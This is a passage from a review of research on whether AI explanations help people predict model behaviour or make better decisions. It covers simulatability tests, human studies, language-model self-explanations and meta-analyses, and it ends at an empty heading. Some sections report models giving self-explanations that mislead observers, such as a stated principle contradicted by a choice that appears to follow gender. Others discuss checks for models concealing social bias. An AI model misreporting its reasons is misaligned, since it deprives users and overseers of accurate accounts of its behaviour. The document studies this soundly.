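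Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that an explanation encoding only the model's output would get a perfect score on such a test. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested something similar in experiments where language models stand in for people. They hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_1", and an explanation that only revealed the names scored higher than every real method they compared it with.

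Researchers also have a practical reason to hide explanations of the test cases. A program has to run the model on a case before it can explain the output, so anyone who has the explanation could have had the output too. But people can use a formula for the whole model before the model has processed the case.

A second problem is that people who know the subject can predict an accurate model's outputs just by giving the right answer. If the model is right 85% of the time, this works for 85% of its outputs. The human test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) seems to have had both problems. Participants apparently saw explanations for the same outputs they were asked to predict, and the researchers had chosen texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate. A better design shows equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs,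 so that someone who always gives the right answer scores only 50%.

### Explanations of single outputs

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal used both safeguards. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and had them predict the outputs of neural networks on two tasks. One was to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to predict from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right a little over 80% of the time. Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation on one task, and ten of them also tried a second kind on the other task:

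- LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for slightly altered versions of a case, and lists the most important features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a condition under which the output will very probably stay the same, such as the review containing the word "bittersweet".
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would change the output.
- The prototype method uses a network that classifies a case by its closest match among stored examples, and shows the person that match.
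- The composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited cases, first without and then with explanations of the original cases. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

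| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped with income records, and prototypes helped with edited cases. Both results are tentative, because about one of the 20 comparisons would pass the test by chance, on average, even if none of the explanations had any effect. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain on income records is also wide, running from about 2 to 20 points. With intervals this wide, the experiment could also have missed useful gains.

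Colin and colleagues object to designs in which the same people always predict first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could improve the second round of predictions. They recruited 1,150 people online and gave each person only one kind of explanation, or none. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this cycle three times. They could look back at the earlier examples instead of relying on memory. Some participants saw highlights unrelated to the model, in case having something extra to look at made people pay more attention.

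There were three tasks. In the first, the model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers tested six attribution methods, all of which highlight parts of an image. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for three of these methods:

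| What participants saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Highlights unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Three of the six methods gave a statistically significant improvement on huskies and wolves, with Grad-CAM giving by far the largest gain. Three methods also gave a significant improvement on leaves, but only SmoothGrad did so on both tasks. None helped with the foxes, which Colin and colleagues say agrees with earlier work on the same large collection of photographs.

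The researchers' explanation is that a highlight shows people where to look but not what to look for. If the snow behind a wolf is highlighted, most people will guess that the model uses snow. If a fox's ear is highlighted, they still don't know whether its width or its shape matters. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Highlights helped less when the regions were more similar. The correlation was strong, but there were only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

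### A formula that people can see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, in which people see the model itself. In their first experiment, 1,250 people tried to predict the outputs of a model that priced New York apartments. For some, the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For others, the model used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, half the people could see the model's internal numbers and half saw only a black box, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation of the model differed.

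Each person first studied ten apartments, along with the model's output and the actual sale price for each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the model's output, saw the real one and estimated the sale price.

The first measure was how well people predicted the model's output. Those who could see the two-feature formula did best, which isn't surprising because they could calculate the answer. For example, an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000. People who could see the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw only a black box. The formula contained everything they needed, but they would have had to multiply and add eight numbers for every apartment.

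The second was how closely people followed the model, and this did not differ between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. For ordinary apartments, people's own estimates were less accurate than the model's, so following the model more closely would have made them more accurate.

The third was whether people noticed the model's large errors. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Surprisingly, people who could see how the model worked made estimates closer to this inflated price than people with a black box did. On another unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price.

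The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, and got very similar results on all three measures.

The researchers suspected that people were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd number of bathrooms. People who had just predicted a high output from the formula may also have kept that figure in mind when they estimated the price. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula were no worse at correcting its errors than those who didn't. In a fourth, 800 people did not have to predict the model's output, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less if they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

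These results complicate Rudin's claim that understandable models have understandable flaws. The researchers designed the unusual apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it added to the price for bathrooms. A readable model can reveal a fault to someone looking for one, as the pneumonia model did. The participants had other tasks, and being able to predict that the model would output $1.5 million didn't make them ask whether the apartment was worth that much.

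### Do better explanations help more?

Researchers often judge explanations by asking users to rate them or by measuring their faithfulness. Neither method has reliably shown whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output, then checked whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the output for the edited case. For film reviews, they estimated that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The range for income records was almost the same. Ratings could still be useful, since LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain on income records. But students also rated the composite highly on those records, and it improved their accuracy by only 0.3 points.

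Colin and colleagues scored their six methods with the usual deletion test of faithfulness, deleting parts of an image instead of words. Methods that scored higher didn't help people more, and may have helped them slightly less. However, the methods also differed in other ways, such as how complicated their highlights looked.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by varying only how correct the explanations were. They simulated a classifier that sorted line graphs into two classes based on one stretch of the line, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight. They showed 200 people highlights that overlapped with the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the classifier's output for 20 more.

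People who saw highlights that were 70% or 55% correct predicted less accurately than those who saw fully correct ones. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a large loss of faithfulness does seem to make prediction harder, but developers may not help users by slightly improving a faithfulness score.

Even with fully correct highlights, only some people predicted well above chance. Some predicted the outputs accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. People's ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, and users of a real black box usually can't tell whether the highlights are correct. Everyone saw some kind of highlight, including during the test, so the experiment doesn't measure how much highlights helped compared with no explanation.

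The older experiments tested models that are now dated, such as a network with two layers of 50 units, so the newer study by Baer and colleagues is useful evidence. They did not repeat any of those experiments exactly, but they also found that many people get little from explanations of single outputs. Their classifier was simulated, so the result doesn't depend on the age of a model. Rawshan and colleagues saw some of the same difficulty. Some students who were shown how important each feature was, but not the direction of its effect, became confused and stopped using the scores. The result for the two-feature formula is even less likely to be out of date, since a weighted sum is no harder to work out now than it was in 2018.

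### Why a rule helps with the next case

A feature attribution is a local explanation, which means that it describes one output. A formula is a general explanation, because it covers every output. The model that priced the apartment at $620,000 used a formula of $100,000, plus $120,000 per bathroom and $400 per square foot, which people could also use to predict its price for another apartment. The attribution showed only that, compared with the average output of $500,000, this apartment's two bathrooms had added $60,000 and its 700 square feet another $60,000.

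Suppose a buyer wants to predict the output for an apartment with one bathroom and 900 square feet. She can calculate from the formula that it will be $580,000, but she can't do this from the attribution, because it shows what two bathrooms added and not what one would add.

A second attribution would help. Suppose that in an apartment with one bathroom and 600 square feet, the bathroom subtracted $60,000 and the area added $20,000. By comparing the two apartments, she can tell that:

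1. One more bathroom is worth $120,000.
2. Another 100 square feet are worth $40,000, or $400 per square foot.
3. The new apartment's single bathroom will subtract $60,000, and its 900 square feet will add $140,000.
4. The output will therefore be $500,000 − $60,000 + $140,000, or $580,000.

She has worked out the rule from two local explanations, but only because the model is a weighted sum. In a black-box model, the value of a second bathroom might depend on the floor area, the building's age and many other features. The rule she inferred from two attributions could then be badly wrong for the third apartment.

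Whether local explanations helped may have depended on whether people could work out a general rule from them. Every income record has the same columns, so a student can compare the weight of education across several people and form a rough rule. The model that classified huskies and wolves also followed a simple rule, which people could guess after seeing the background highlighted a few times. Two film reviews may share hardly any important words, which makes a rule harder to form.

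Local explanations should also be more useful for cases that closely resemble the one explained. In Hase and Bansal's results, the five kinds of explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points on edited cases and only 0.2 points on new ones. Memory may account for part of that difference, because students could see the explanations while predicting the edited cases but had to remember them for the new ones. Even a small edit can take a case beyond what an explanation covers. In one edited review, "bittersweet" became "teary" and a few other words changed. Anchor's explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. Students made 13 predictions for this review after seeing explanations of various kinds, and only 7 were right.

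People also need a rule that is short enough to use, and preferably to remember. The eight-feature formula was general, but that wasn't enough. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's output for it. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments made estimates closer to the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned how much a bathroom and a square foot added to the model's price, and had begun to price apartments the same way.

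## Do language models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour?

The people who best predicted the apartment model's outputs could see a two-feature formula. Nobody can write down so short a formula for a large language model, but the model can explain its answers in words, and those explanations may contain a general rule. If a model rejects a loan application and explains that the income was below $30,000, a reader will expect it to reject a similar applicant who earns $25,000. The reader will be right only if the model applies the same rule to both applicants.

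Researchers have mostly tested this by using other language models as observers and measuring the simulatability gain. These observers usually predict a model's answers to similar questions better when they have seen its explanations. When people took a similar test, seeing the explanations made them much more confident but hardly more accurate.

### Measuring the gain

An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from an explanation, while one who is right half the time can gain 50. To compare such cases, Mayne and colleagues divide the simulatability gain by the most it could have been:

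normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.33. The observer makes a third fewer errors. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 15 errors in every hundred predictions and caused five new ones. If accuracy instead fell from 0.70 to 0.61, the normalised gain would be −0.30.

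The normalised gain becomes erratic when the observer already predicts well without explanations. At an accuracy of 0.98, one more correct prediction in a hundred raises it by 0.5.

### Eighteen models and five observers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families. They turned records from six public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees who quit, into short descriptions, each with a yes-or-no question. A seventh dataset contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. They drew 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each dataset and used five language models as observers. The table shows the observers' average accuracy for six of the 18 models. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

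| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28% |

Across all 18 models, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or from 11% to 37% when normalised. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. The small Gemma model in the table had the highest gain of all.

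The normalised gain varied widely by subject. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the car dilemmas, where some models' explanations made the observers' predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%.

No explanation could have raised these figures to 100%, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect by running two of the models repeatedly. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved about 35% for each, so most of the shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

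### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation might help prediction just by giving a sensible argument for the answer, which any competent model could write. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced normalised gains of 30% to 36%, averaged by family, and the replacements produced 28% to 33%.

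The self-explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and all five differences were statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee having joined recently, while Sonnet's cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers when the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

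But the replacements still supplied about nine tenths of the benefit. A user who only wants to predict the model may not care where the information comes from. The source matters more if the benefit is used as evidence that explanations are faithful, because explanations from another company's model can't be based on what happened inside this one. Perhaps the models weigh evidence in similar ways, so one model's explanation often describes another's behaviour fairly well.

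Observers expected small edits to change the answer more often than they did, and some of the benefit also came from correcting this. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, one observer wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. An explanation that cites a patient's chest pain could have this effect just by reminding the observer that the patient still has chest pain in the second question.

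### When every observer is wrong

For some questions, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading and estimate that they make up 5% to 15% of the total, depending on the model.

In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to go straight again if the men and women changed places. When they did, it swerved and hit the men. Both choices spared the women, so gender may have mattered more than the stated principle, although one pair of answers can't prove it. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

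The 5% to 15% figure probably overstates how often explanations mislead observers. It includes every case in which all five observers were wrong when given the explanation, even if they would also have been wrong without it. In some of these cases, the explanation may have failed to help, or the model may have given an answer it rarely gives.

Mayne and colleagues also looked for signs that models were hiding social bias. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, then changed its prediction when these changed. Across the income questions, though, observers were more likely to be misled when the two people differed in education or occupation, and no more likely when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests the models had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant features, but the average result doesn't rule out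 concealment in particular cases.

### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as automated observers. They recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly. The students saw GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without explanations and then with them. There were seven kinds of follow-up, with 100 questions of each kind:

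| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Adds an "if" that changes a key condition | 36% | 40% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| **Overall, as reported** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

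Over the same two rounds, the students' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth claim in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". This is too strong for humans, whose accuracy fell on one kind of question and stayed the same on another. The overall gain of two points is about 14 extra correct predictions in 700, and Hong and Roth report no significance test. Treating the two rounds as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. This interval is only a rough guide, because a proper test would have to pair the answers and allow for each student answering many questions. In the body of the paper, Hong and Roth describe the improvement as modest and uneven.

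Practice could also explain some of the change, because every student first made predictions without explanations. Colin and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for the same weakness. But practice alone seems unlikely to have raised confidence by more than a full point.

The follow-ups with an "if" show why a sensible explanation may not be enough. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, serve a different purpose and would probably get damaged. The follow-up was whether the Oscars would work if someone altered them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The answer should change if shape and weight were decisive, but stay the same if the damage was. The explanation doesn't rank its reasons, so the reader has to guess. On questions of this kind, the students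 did worse than a coin toss in both rounds.

The students also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up, but misled students when they included a vivid detail that turned out to be irrelevant. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. A student took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

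### Why the automated judges gained more

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 0.30 and GPT-4.1's by about 0.15, compared with 0.02 for the students.

The students had to choose yes or no every time, but the judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. The table shows the effect of this when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and wrote the follow-up questions. The last row gives the accuracy each judge could have expected by tossing a coin instead of declining.

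| | Weaker judge, without | Weaker judge, with | Stronger judge, without | Stronger judge, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it tried to answer | 57% | 91% | 77% | 92% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 84% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Accuracy if declining is wrong | 48% | 81% | 66% | 81% |
| Accuracy with coin tosses | 69% | 85% | 78% | 85% |

Explanations mainly made the judges willing to guess more often. If coin tosses replace the answers they declined to give, the weaker judge's gain falls from 33 points to about 16, and the stronger judge's from 15 to about 7. The true benefit could be even smaller, because the judges might have done better than a coin toss if forced to answer those questions. But they answered many more questions with slightly higher accuracy, so the explanations may well have given them useful information.

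The judges were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions both answered, a judge made the same prediction as the students only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person with the same question.

### Observers that answer the question themselves

An automated observer may predict another model's answers without learning anything about that model, because both have learned from similar text. Poché and colleagues studied this in September 2026 with classifiers that sorted short texts, such as by the profession of the person described. The classifier was right on only half the test cases, so an observer that always gave the correct label would predict the classifier's answer 50% of the time.

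On several datasets, an observer that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70% at predicting the classifier's outputs. Even if the observer predicted all of the classifier's correct outputs, it would also have had to predict 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 70%. It had seen no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so it must have made many of the same mistakes on its own.

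Adding explanations changed few of the observers' predictions. Three of the four observers did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth did slightly worse. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. One method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", but observers scored 71.2% with either. Explanations made a clearer difference on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, where the observers couldn't rely as much on their own judgement.

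An observer that can solve the task itself does well without explanations, which leaves less for them to add and makes them look less useful. Hiding the names of the classes prevents this, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names, which makes it look more useful than it is.

Neither problem seems to account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. Their observers could already see the possible answers, so there were no hidden names to leak. The models being predicted were right on only about 58% of the questions that had a correct answer, so an observer could not have done well just by answering correctly. An observer might have assumed that the other model would make the same mistakes it would, but it could have done that without an explanation, and the gain is measured against accuracy without one.

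Their results depend on the observer, though. The three weaker observers gained 11 to 12 points from explanations, while the two stronger ones gained about 5. This is partly because the stronger observers were already more accurate, but the difference remains after normalising, with gains of about 34% for the weaker three and 24% for the stronger two. Poché and colleagues used observers with no more than 15 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to stronger ones either.

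### Training models to explain themselves

If self-explanations are often wrong, developers might train models to give better ones. This requires examples in which someone knows what caused the model's behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) produced thousands of such examples automatically. A language model reads another model's responses to real users, picks out an odd behaviour, edits the prompt in various ways and counts how often the behaviour comes back.

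In one case, a user showed Google's Gemma 3 27B a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma's explanation was that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The input names caused this mistake, as Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 responses when the investigating program renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change what they had just done. The training also worked on a different kind of test, in which users described a quarrel and added their own opinion about who was at fault, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference and 9% of those where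 it hadn't. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that only read the conversation, were 67% and 12%. A larger Qwen model did less well, and still almost always answered no after training.

These yes-or-no answers are of limited use, because someone must already suspect the names "max" and "min" before asking about them, and could then test that suspicion by renaming them and running the model again. A written explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations, which helped weak observers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

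The same explanations can easily improve one observer's predictions and worsen another's. Suppose the explanations are right about 70% of edits and observers believe them. An observer who would have been right 60% of the time without them gains 10 percentage points, and one who would have been right 80% of the time loses 10. A developer who tested the explanations only on weak observers would conclude that they worked.

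Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has information about itself that another model couldn't learn. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first. The second model predicted just as well. This appears to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, but the other models in that experiment had learned nothing about the model being predicted. They were explaining their own answers, which happened to match its answers. A model may have better information about its own behaviour than another model does, but lose that advantage once the other model has been trained on thousands of examples of that behaviour.

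Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that turn a model's internal numbers into descriptions in words, and these did not help either. Without a tool, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't. With a tool, it did so 80.8% to 81.2% of the time. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the odd behaviour, but rarely connected the two. One tool's descriptions named the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. Self-explanations do name causes, though sometimes the wrong ones.

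### Whether the results apply to newer models

The students in Hong and Roth's experiment saw explanations from GPT-4, an old model by 2026. Newer models' explanations might help people more, but we can't infer this from the gains of automated observers, because those observers gained much more than the students did even with the same model.

Mayne and colleagues tested models released up to late 2025. Their results give little reason to expect explanations to improve automatically as models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower normalised gain than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro had a lower one than Gemini 3 Flash. Letting a model reason for longer before answering helped slightly for Sonnet and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2. How developers train a model may matter more. Explanations from the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released copies from each stage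 of training, became more useful during the later stages, when the developers trained the models to follow instructions and solve problems.

The models in these experiments also had no obvious reason to misreport how they reached an answer. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations from a model trying to hide its reasons would still help predict its behaviour.

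## Do explanations help people judge individual cases with an AI's advice?

People who consult a model usually care more about the case in front of them than about the model. A radiologist who sees an AI's score for an X-ray, for example, wants to know whether the patient has a lung lesion. Her aided accuracy is how often she is right after seeing the AI's advice. Experiments on whether explanations improve aided accuracy seem to conflict, partly because researchers compare it with different baselines.

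### Three baselines

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collected results from earlier experiments. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with explained advice from an AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. The apartment experiments gave a similar result. People's price estimates were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model's own estimates were off by $200,000.

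In the hotel study, people who had the AI's help were more than 23 points more accurate than people working alone, but they would have gained another 12 points by copying all the AI's answers. Neither comparison shows whether the explanations helped, because the AI's answers without explanations might have helped just as much.

| Explained advice compared with | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|
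| The person alone | The advice and the explanation together helped. |
| The person with bare advice | The explanation itself helped. |
| The better of the person and the AI | The combination did better than either could alone. |

Researchers use "complementary performance" or "synergy" to mean that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This matters most to an organisation that is free to automate a decision. If the law requires a judge to decide, it may be enough that she decides better with the AI's help than without it. But finding out what an explanation adds requires comparing advice that includes an explanation with the same advice without one.

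### Average effects

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which people chose between answers that were objectively right or wrong. He compared AI advice that came with explanations to no support (4,589 participants) and to AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants).

Because some tasks are harder than others, he expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*:

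*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>) / *s*.

*M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If people average 65% without help and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means an average of about 70% with help. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

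AI advice with explanations improved people's judgments by a *g* of 0.52 compared with no support, but by only 0.09 compared with advice without explanations. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanations would add about 0.9 percentage points. Haag concludes that most of the improvement comes from the AI's advice itself.

Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. The gain over advice without explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. When he left out the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no support, however, the effect was larger in the low-risk studies.

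Results varied somewhat between studies, but most of the variation came from five of the 68 comparisons with advice without explanations. Without those five, the average effect was almost unchanged, at 0.10, and the remaining results were fairly consistent, so the small average doesn't seem to hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. The effect also didn't differ significantly by kind of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations.

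Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people working with an AI against the most demanding baseline, which was whichever of the two did better alone. They analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to the second result, which was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without.

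| Comparison | Source | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no support | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Any AI help and the person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Explained advice and bare advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Any AI help and the better of person and AI | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

These results are consistent with each other. AI advice usually helps people, explanations add little further benefit, and people often lose some of the AI's accuracy by overruling it when it is right.

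Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and co-authors in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

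The AI alone did better than people alone in about two thirds of the comparisons, so the negative average partly reflects which tasks researchers chose. AI systems have improved a great deal since June 2023. If the pattern still holds, people working with an AI will now do worse than the AI alone on more tasks, with or without explanations.

### Explanations that made people agree more

Bansal and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had given explanations little chance to help people and AI together do better than either alone, because the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. They therefore chose test cases on which the two were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school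 admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 logic questions. In pilot tests, people had been right on 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of logic questions.

About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no help. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as 62.7% for "positive". The rest also saw one of these explanations:

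- highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, or for the logic questions, a short argument for it;
- the same for the AI's two most likely answers, so that people also saw the case against its first choice;
- an adaptive version, which explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't.

For the reviews, some people saw an adaptive version with phrases a researcher had picked by hand, in case the automatic highlights were too poor to be useful. After each answer, everyone learned whether they were right, and they earned more for correct answers. On the reviews, just copying the AI would not earn them the extra bonus for high accuracy.

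On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer. The results on the other tasks were similar. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but none of the explanations, including the hand-picked phrases, significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence.

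On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more willing to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The AI was right on 42 reviews in each set and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 would make up for a loss of about five points on the eight.

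The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its answer explained were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. One participant wrote that they stopped taking its advice after it led to two wrong answers.

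With adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer herself. The adaptive explanations also couldn't warn her when the AI was confident but wrong.

### Does feedback make explanations useful?

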